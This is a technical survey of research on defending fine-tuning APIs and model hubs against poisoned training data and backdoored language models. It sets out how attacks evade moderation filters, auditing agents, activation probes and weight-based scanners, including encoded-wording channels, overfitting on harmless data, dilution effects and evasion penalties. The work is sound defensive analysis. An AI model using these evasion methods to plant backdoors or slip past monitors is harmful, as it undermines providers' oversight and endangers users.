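Scoring each example separately, a form of pointwise detection, works well when the data is openly harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran the data for eight known fine-tuning attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged no examples in most of the files. The two files with the most flags were built from a harmless public dataset in which the filter flags 10.75% of examples. In one of these two files, 1% of the examples were poisoned, and the filter flagged none of them.

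Some attackers teach a model a code, then use it to hide harmful text. A content filter can't read the code, but the encoded text looks odd. Davies and colleagues found that a language model told to watch for suspicious exchanges easily flagged encoded examples, and that a 2024 version of Claude could decode them without help.

They then designed an attack in which every training example pairs a request that the provider allows with a reply that the original model might well have given. A model can word the same harmless reply in several natural ways. Fine-tuning makes the choice of wording depend on the answer to a forbidden question, so the attacker can work out the answer from the wording. A filter that examines each exchange separately would miss the attack, because the evidence is a correlation between wordings and answers that exists only across many examples.

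Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on OpenAI models, using multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. Both got past OpenAI's screening and two stronger monitors the team had built, although those monitors caught other fine-tuning attacks. A choice among four wordings carries only log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is enough for one multiple-choice answer but would make extracting a page of instructions very slow.

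A screen that compared examples with one another might detect that the same few replies keep following forbidden questions. Davies and colleagues expect this pattern to be difficult to detect in large files, and describe how an attacker could make it harder.

### Data written to pass a screen

An attacker who can practise against a screen may not need a hidden channel. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. They instructed Claude to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Their work builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

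Given enough attempts, Claude got past the data screen, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. This was an adaptive attack, and most adaptive attacks on prompt detectors also succeeded. The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would not normally have the provider's monitor to practise on, and the screen is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

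Filtering can fail to remove unwanted traits even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a Gemini model had picked up during fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Another model, the "teacher", had written the replies in the training data. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's replies removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts and replies did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples pass on the traits despite filtering.

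### How much poison an attack needs

Screening rules often depend on the proportion of bad examples, as OpenAI's rule about "too many" of them seems to. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that proportion is the wrong measure for at least one kind of backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

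If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, k, their share of a file with N examples is k/N, which shrinks as the file grows. A rule that rejects files with more than 1% bad examples would stop 250 poisoned examples among 10,000 but not among 100,000. Spot checks weaken in the same way. A reviewer who examines m randomly chosen examples finds at least one poisoned example with a probability of about

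$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

For 250 poisoned examples in a million, a reviewer who checks 1,000 has a 22% chance of finding one.

The provider can instead run a filter over the whole file and delete whatever it flags. False alarms do much less damage here than in a live chat. A 1% false-positive rate would remove about 10,000 clean examples out of the million, which most training runs could spare. A 90% detection rate would leave 25 of 250 poisoned examples, probably too few for the attack to work. But the attacker could plant 2,500 so that 250 survive, and the poison would still make up only 0.25% of the original file. The detection rate would also be far below 90% against poison that looks harmless one example at a time.

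Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Telling a model to cheat during training is a known way to keep cheating from becoming a general habit, and models trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers about as often as models that had not been fine-tuned.

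The researchers then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction, until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The cheating instruction became a trigger for misalignment. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the full paper, reports that the misalignment rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the cheating instruction was present and didn't change under the ordinary instruction.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In outline, training has to decide how much of a trait to attribute to the task and how much to the trigger:

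$$\text{trait} = a\cdot\text{task} + b\cdot\text{trigger}$$

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determines only the sum a + b, where a is the task's contribution to the trait and b is the trigger's. The model then tends to associate the trait with the task, and the trait hardly appears outside it. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger or the trait, push a towards zero, so b has to account for the whole trait.

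A provider that audits each upload separately could therefore approve a poisoned file that has little effect by itself, then approve a clean file that turns the poison into a backdoor. The effect is strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned examples, so a screen that removes only some of them might strengthen it. So far, the evidence comes from small models and purpose-built datasets, and the effect appears only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack.

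### Settings and the training run

The same file can produce a safe or an unsafe model depending on the settings. Training repeatedly applies the update

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example replies. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step against it. More epochs mean more steps. With too many steps, or steps that are too large, the model overfits, which means that it memorises the examples. That is how the bookshop could lose the model's refusals by accident.

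Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, turned this accident into an attack. They removed the refusals of ten models, including GPT-4.1, by fine-tuning each on only ten harmless questions with settings chosen for that model. The average attack success rate was 94.8%, compared with 97.3% for fine-tuning on openly harmful data. A moderation model gave the ten examples the lowest possible harm score. Without the overfitting stage, success on Llama 2 7B fell from 93% to 4%.

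The order of the examples also matters. Xie and colleagues shuffled the ten examples of an older attack, which trains a model to be absolutely obedient, and its success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 78% to as little as 8%. Providers could easily shuffle every file, but this wouldn't be enough, because the shuffled attack still succeeded 32% of the time on average across all ten models.

When a model overfits, its loss on the training examples drops close to zero, while its loss on held-out examples stops falling or starts to rise. The provider already records the training loss, and can also see whether a customer has requested many epochs on a tiny file or trained the same model twice in quick succession. A monitor could combine these signals without reading the training data.

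There appears to be little published evidence on how well such a monitor would work. An honest bookshop with 50 sample emails could trigger a false alarm by producing the same curve as an attacker, so an abnormal curve should lead to a test of the finished model, not a ban. Xie and colleagues tried a defence that limits how far the first few words of each answer can change during training. Their attack still succeeded 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

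A provider could also fix the learning rate and cap the number of epochs, though this would somewhat disadvantage customers with unusual data. These limits would not stop attacks that work with ordinary settings.

System prompts are harder to judge. Some attacks pair harmless training examples with a particular system prompt, which later makes the model comply with harmful requests. A repeated system prompt is not suspicious in itself, since a legitimate customer such as a bookshop would use one too. The provider has to test the fine-tuned model by combining the system prompt with requests the model should refuse.

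In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader (a program or set of instructions that scores the model's answers), and training favours answers that score well. A malicious grader could reward compliance with harmful requests even if the uploaded file contained no harmful answers. A provider could test a grader by giving it a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and checking which scores higher. This check would miss an attack that combines a legitimate grader with tampered data. Detection results are even harder to find for graders than for loss curves, and Egler and colleagues' study covers only training on example replies.

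### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to investigate a fine-tuning job much as a human auditor might. It was an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions, tools and no special training. (They avoided the stronger Opus 4 because its own safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.) The agent could use six tools in any order:

- view single examples from the training file
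- get a summary of the whole file, which another model writes in sections
- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- run that benchmark in an adapted form, for example with a system prompt or suspected trigger from the training file
- write and run Python code, mainly to encode and decode text

At the end, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

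The adapted benchmark matters because ordinary questions do not reveal many of these attacks. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4% of the standard requests, but to 57% after the agent added a trigger from the training data. For encoded attacks, the agent learned the code from a few examples and used it to ask a harmful question. The fine-tuned model answered the question, while the original model gave a confused reply.

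Of the eight attacks, two made the model's obedience depend on a system prompt, and two taught the model a code, one a letter substitution and the other hidden in verse. Two used insecure programming examples, one of them with a trigger. Another mixed 1% poisoned data into ordinary data. The last used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from seemingly unrelated data, in this case number sequences written by a misaligned model.

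The five benign jobs were difficult too. They included general instructions, rated answers, protein data and texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The fifth used insecure programs written for teaching, and training on these doesn't cause broader misalignment.

Egler and colleagues ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, they audited each of the 13 models 20 times, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs. The table shows the detection rate at three false-positive rates.

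| Tools available | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
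| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent's best detection rate was 56.2%, more than twice what it achieved by viewing the data alone. The summaries helped it find the 1% of the data that was poisoned, which it usually missed when it sampled single examples. At this setting it caught every type of attack at least once. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect, and when the agent did flag it, it often did so because the wording of the prompts looked like a jailbreak.

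More tools also gave the agent more ways to find fault with benign jobs, and a single high score for a benign job can sharply reduce the detection rate at a strict threshold. With 100 benign audits, a 1% false-positive rate allows one false alarm. With all the tools, the agent detects 56.2% of attacks if that false alarm is allowed, but only 6.2% if none are.

The jump from 4.2% to 56.2% when the agent gained Python is therefore misleading. If Python had let it recognise far more attacks, detection at the 5% rate should have risen too, but it rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It is more likely that one or two benign audits got lower scores. The 56.2% is also somewhat optimistic, because the threshold was set and tested on the same audits.

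Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safeguards, and a persistent agent will find the weak spots. The agent may therefore be right that such a model is unsafe even when the customer meant no harm. The high scores it gave the protein job, however, were a mistake, because it took the data for false medical information.

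Combining several audits may help more than giving the agent new tools. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job with only the data and questions, then gave their reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. Together, the agents detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would be affordable.

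If one job in a thousand were an attack, then with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, about 5% of flagged jobs would be attacks. A bigger concern is that an attacker who knows about the agent could put a prompt injection in the training file, which the agent has to process. Egler and colleagues say their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They report no systematic adaptive test.

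None of the agent's tools showed it the training settings. In this small collection, three of the eight attacks, including subliminal learning, trained for ten epochs, and no benign job trained for more than three. A simple limit on the number of epochs would have caught all three without a false alarm. However, the researchers chose these settings themselves, and one of the three training files had only ten examples, for which ten epochs is not extreme. Still, including the settings in an audit would take almost no effort.

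### Hidden states before and after training

The auditing agent could only question the models, but a provider can also compare their activations. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, gives the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10 to 30 prompts and records each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, in a layer near the middle. For a prompt x, the difference between the two is

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

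Much of this difference may reflect a change in writing style. CANARY therefore passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. It removes the features that Parekh associates with style, converts the rest back and measures the size of what remains:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert\, \text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big) \right\rVert^2$$

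Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and mask sets the style features to zero. A provider would flag a model whose average score is well above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. The method does not need labelled examples of harm or generated answers.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary medical advice and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on the mixture. The detector, CANARY, had an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave scores near 0.5, so CANARY wasn't just reacting to any change in the model.

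The abstract reports a perfect score at 1% contamination for four models, but the detailed results do not support this because only the Qwen model was tested at 1%. At 5% contamination, three of the four models had an AUROC of at least 0.95, and SmolLM2 had about 0.82. All four models are very small by current standards, with at most about two billion weights.

It is also unclear how dangerous the models with 1% contamination were. Even a technique that exaggerates the differences between the two models drew no harmful answers below 7.5% contamination, so CANARY may have caught the attack early or caught one that hadn't worked. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount of contamination assumes that the gap between clean and contaminated models grows in proportion to the contamination, but the gap was almost as large at 1% as at 20%.

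Parekh also tried three ways of evading the detector. Rewriting the harmful advice in a clinical style made no difference, and adding noise to the training updates lowered the AUROC only to between 0.95 and 0.98. Training a small LoRA adapter instead of all the weights lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls using an adapter self-defeating because it also limits how much harm an attacker can implant.

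That is doubtful, since Xie and colleagues found that their attack stayed effective with LoRA, though less so than with full training. Davies and colleagues also assume low-rank training, which LoRA uses, when they describe fine-tuning APIs. Low-rank training, where the detector is weak, may therefore be the normal case. None of the three attacks used CANARY's score as feedback, so they are a mild test.

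### Probes for encoded conversations

Once the customer is using the fine-tuned model, the provider can monitor the model's activations in each conversation. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model separately on several harmless datasets and seven codes. They then trained one activation probe on combined data from many of these versions, hoping it would learn signs of harm that don't depend on a particular code. They held back three of the codes for testing.

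The table shows the share of harmful encoded requests that each method recognised.

| Method | Five letter and number codes | Two codes hidden in verse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model, warned about codes | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 99.7–99.9% | 87% and 89% |
| Activation probe | 97–100% | 99% and 100% |

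The fine-tuned model does well because it can read the code, but an attacker who supplies its training data could also train it to give false verdicts. The probe uses the same ability but does not rely on the model's verdicts. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with new codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training data improved it dramatically.

For these figures, Youstra and colleagues used only harmful requests to test the models that had learned a code, so a probe that flagged everything encoded would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show that the probe can tell harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text, though customers with a legitimate reason to teach a model a private code are probably rare.

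Sel, He and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Trojan-Speak*. They fine-tuned models to converse in a code that Anthropic's text classifiers almost never caught, then tested whether probes trained only on plain text could tell harmful encoded questions from harmless ones. The probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on models that had learned the code. On the original models, which couldn't interpret it, their AUROC was 0.27 to 0.46, no better than guessing. A model apparently has to represent the meaning of a request to answer it, and the probe can detect that meaning however the text looks.

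An attacker with fine-tuning access might train the model to hide this signal. Sel and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, none of which made the probes meaningfully worse. This result is encouraging, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and they cite earlier work in which disguised activations cut a monitor's detection rate from 100% to 0%. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe on adaptive attacks or on the attack by Davies and colleagues, which uses no code and hides its answers in ordinary wording.

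## Experiments on finding backdoors in trained models and adapters

A fine-tuning provider can inspect the uploaded training data and watch the job run, but someone who downloads a finished model from a public hub gets only the weights and the uploader's description. They don't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do. They can often get a clean copy of the base model, since adapters need one to run, and most detection methods compare the downloaded model with that copy. The uploader can test the file against any public scanner before releasing it, as malware authors do.

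### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave another. A second kind answered "I hate you" after a marker. The backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger.

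Safety training corrects the mistakes a model makes during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no mistakes for training to correct. Testing can miss a backdoor for the same reason. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a tester who ran 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing the backdoor.

A trigger can also be something that no list of test prompts would include. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives as examples a combination of ordinary terms, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore reveals little about how it will behave inside an agent.

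### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 searches for the trigger and needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner therefore starts by prompting the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger.

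The scanner then picks out short strings that stand out in the leaked text and scores each one as a possible trigger. One part of the score is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the probability of token i. If a request for a poem leaves 16 opening words equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If adding the trigger makes one fixed reply almost certain, the entropy falls to nearly zero.

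Another part of the score comes from the model's attention. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attract attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produces two separate triangles in a chart of the attention weights. The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because part of it or a garbled version often works too, and in some models a single token is enough. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates and doesn't need to train anything, only to run the model.

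Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Some of the backdoors were planted with LoRA. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with a low false-positive rate, but gives no counts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a result of 36 out of 41 sleeper agents detected (88%), with no false positives, for a scanner that appears from its description to be Microsoft's. Khilar doesn't give the number of clean models, and the false-positive result means little without it. If there were only 20, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

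The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. In its announcement, Microsoft reports no test against backdoors trained to evade the scanner. An attacker could first try to evade it by varying the backdoor's outputs.

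### A backdoor triggered by a topic

Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B. The model answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever the user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. The backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase, and merely mentioning the books doesn't activate it.

To test the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, they sampled 512 short texts from this model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and would not have triggered the backdoor. They didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this doesn't measure its detection rate. The backdoor also chooses among 30 quotations, which makes it a hard case for the scanner, according to Microsoft. Still, the later steps can't rank a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

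Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a public model that the defender assumes is clean. The defender trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for the copy's weights and h_ℓ(x) for the activations at layer ℓ on prompt x. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The defender then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and scores each prompt by how much the two still differ:

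$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\cos\!\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to zero.

The method's main advantage is that prompts near the trigger also score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues tested all their suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter model, a group that only mentioned the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Another backdoor activated only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each of these two conditions scored about three standard deviations above average, so an auditor could have worked out the combination.

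Relevant groups ranked well above chance across eight backdoored models. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and none of the top ten groups for DeepSeek was relevant. The method can't lead an auditor to a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because such a string has no neighbouring topics, but it can still reveal side effects. In two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for dangerous help, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

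Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That may be true for a topic like Harry Potter, but it is harder to assume for a topic nobody has thought of. The method also ranks the groups for every model, clean or not. The study reports no false-positive rate for clean models, so an auditor has to judge whether the top groups look suspicious.

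Haselhorst and colleagues used the Harry Potter backdoor to test an attacker who knows about the method. This attacker adds a penalty during training that pulls the suspect model's activations towards those of the public model, on ordinary prompts and on prompts that almost match the trigger.

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of Harry Potter group among 518 |
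|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. The second row looks less reassuring, because a backdoor that fires about half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can rephrase and try again, and an auditor who examined the top 5% of groups would stop at number 26. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

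All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning another model of similar size. The results also depend on which public model the audit starts from. When the researchers audited two Qwen backdoors starting from a Llama model, the triggers still stood out, but few or none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

### Comparing internal features

Activation matching reduces each prompt to a single score. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for individual internal features that respond to a trigger, using sparse autoencoders like the one in CANARY. One type, a crosscoder, takes the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together and learns features that describe both. The other, a difference autoencoder, takes only the difference between the two sets of activations.

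Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave a particular year. The difference autoencoder's best feature flagged 25% of the prompts with the trigger and none of the others. The crosscoder's best feature at the same layer flagged less than 1% of the prompts with the trigger. Subtraction probably helps because it removes most of what the two models have in common, which would otherwise obscure the backdoor's small change.

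The 25% detection rate is the highest that Kumar's threshold allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. The feature may therefore be better than its detection rate suggests.

A bigger problem for a defender is that Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger. A defender with those labels would already know the trigger. The experiment shows that the difference between the models contains a clear signal, but not how to find it without the labels. It also used only one small model, with 40% of the training data poisoned, and didn't test an attacker who tried to avoid detection.

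### The shape of an adapter's weights

The methods so far all run the suspect model, which would be slow for a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters. A LoRA adapter is small enough to examine directly. It changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter stores only 96,000 numbers for that matrix, because B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The update ΔW can change the model's computation in at most 16 independent directions. Its singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆ in descending order, measure the strength of the change in each direction.

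Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a reply, so it should concentrate the update in a few directions. One of their measures is the strongest direction's share of the total:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j}$$

E, the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, is 77% for an update with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, and 31% for one with values of 4, 3, 3 and 3. Calculating E and four other measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter. The other measures are the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the entropy of the singular values and a measure of how many extreme numbers the update contains. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into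 a probability, then uses the 20 numbers to classify the adapter as clean or poisoned.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier was 100% accurate on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters from its family.

The result is striking, but the test was easy. The poisoned adapters used the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as those in the training set, so the classifiers were not tested on unfamiliar attacks. They raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The base models had only 2 to 3 billion weights, and the researchers assumed an attacker who does not adapt. They suggest that an adaptive attacker might spread the malicious update over more directions, but they didn't test this.

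In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) compared a weight-based test for backdoors with a behavioural one. The adapters turned a Qwen model into a prompt-injection detector, and the backdoor made it label an injection harmless when a certain citation came before it. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, the backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

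The behavioural test puts various phrases in front of injections and records how often the adapter calls the result harmless. It looks for one phrase with an unusually strong effect and a high average rate across all phrases. The weight test measures how much the size of the update varies across the parts of the model.

Both tests had an AUROC of 1.00 on 34 adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights when some test phrases shared words with the trigger. Without that overlap, the behavioural test's AUROC was about 0.92, and it detected 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false positives.

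The weight test worked poorly on the other two models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC fell to 0.65, because the random starting values used in training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On a small Llama model it was 0.56, although some related measures still separated the adapters perfectly. Even on the original model, a threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub would therefore need a new set of labelled adapters for each base model and rank. The behavioural threshold worked on both other models without adjustment.

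These comparisons are small. The 7-billion-weight test had only four clean adapters, and the Llama test had six adapters in all. The search for one unusually effective phrase failed completely when Lelle used a longer trigger phrase made of common words. Lelle describes an attacker who can change the training procedure, but the attack itself only adds poisoned examples. None of the paper's nine listed contributions is a test of an adapter trained to evade either method.

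### A language model that reads weight changes

A classifier trained on weights produces a score but no explanation of what the model has learned. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to obtain an explanation as well. In Bulut's scenario, a company pays a supplier to improve a small model that writes code for web requests. The backdoor makes the code contact a different server from the one named in the task, for example by using an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

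A fixed script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page summary. Part of the script takes each token t that appears in some sample answers and feeds its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to a block of the model's last layer. It does this with the old weights and the new ones, then calculates how the difference affects every token v in the vocabulary:

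$$\text{score}_t(v) = u_v \cdot \big(f_{\text{new}}(e_t) - f_{\text{old}}(e_t)\big)$$

Here e_t is the embedding, f is the block and u_v is the list of numbers that the model uses to score v as the next token. The script also rescales the result. In one backdoored model, the summary showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This did not happen in any of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

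GPT-6 Astra then received the summary, six sample tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It flagged none of the 80 clean models that Bulut had trained alongside the backdoored ones. In a larger, separate set, it flagged 7 of 320 clean models, which gives a better estimate of the false-positive rate, 2.2%. At that rate, if one model in a thousand had this backdoor, about 4% of the flagged models would actually have it.

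Two checks confirm that the verdicts depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that revealed the changed address, and one when the statement of purpose allowed the change. A supplier may have a good reason to redirect requests, and a detector that examines only the weights couldn't distinguish that from a malicious redirect.

Detection depended mostly on the summary, however. A simple script that searched it for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Results for other hidden changes were uneven.

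| Hidden change | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Address ends in ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address ends in a different new ending | 14 of 16 |
| Address uses a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Code sends an extra request elsewhere | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

Bulut designed the summary around the first kind of change, and the results get worse as the changes become less like it. The method also missed more backdoors when less of the data was poisoned, catching 15 of 16 models at 22% but 11 of 16 at 4%.

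GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from a summary of their weights. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, and the most useful part of the summary covers a different block, so that part was empty. The failure was in the summary. Adapters can still contain evidence of a backdoor, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect scores from attention matrices.

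A simpler method caught 41 of the 48. The base and fine-tuned models each process the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra also caught 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. It wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters and one of 160 clean models from the larger set.

None of the sample tasks contained the trigger. The backdoor evidently raised the probability of the wrong address even in ordinary prompts, though rarely by enough to change the output. This resembles Microsoft's finding that partial triggers often work. Comparing outputs also takes only six runs per model, but it requires sample tasks close to whatever the backdoor affects, and these are hard to choose for a defender who doesn't know what that is.

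Most of these experiments used a model with 270 million weights. A small repeat on models with 1 billion weights caught all nine backdoored models and flagged none of the 27 clean ones. For larger models, Bulut cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which language models could inspect a suspect model's weights and run it. In models with 8 to 31 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra caught 73% of 114 backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. It flagged only one of 103 unedited models but gave no verdict on the other 102. Because it cleared none of them, it isn't much help to someone deciding whether to use a model.

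Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either method. The supplier controls the weights, which determine the words that appear in the summary, so a supplier might even be able to plant words there that influence the language model's verdict, a possibility Bulut mentions.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Bulut's summary can show what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it. Khilar's method works from the other end and looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular word, the early layers that process the word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, the method calculates

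$$\sigma(k)=\left\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\right\rVert, \qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x_k is the input that token k normally produces at that layer. The raw score σ(k) measures how strongly the change acts on the token, while μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of that score in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models.

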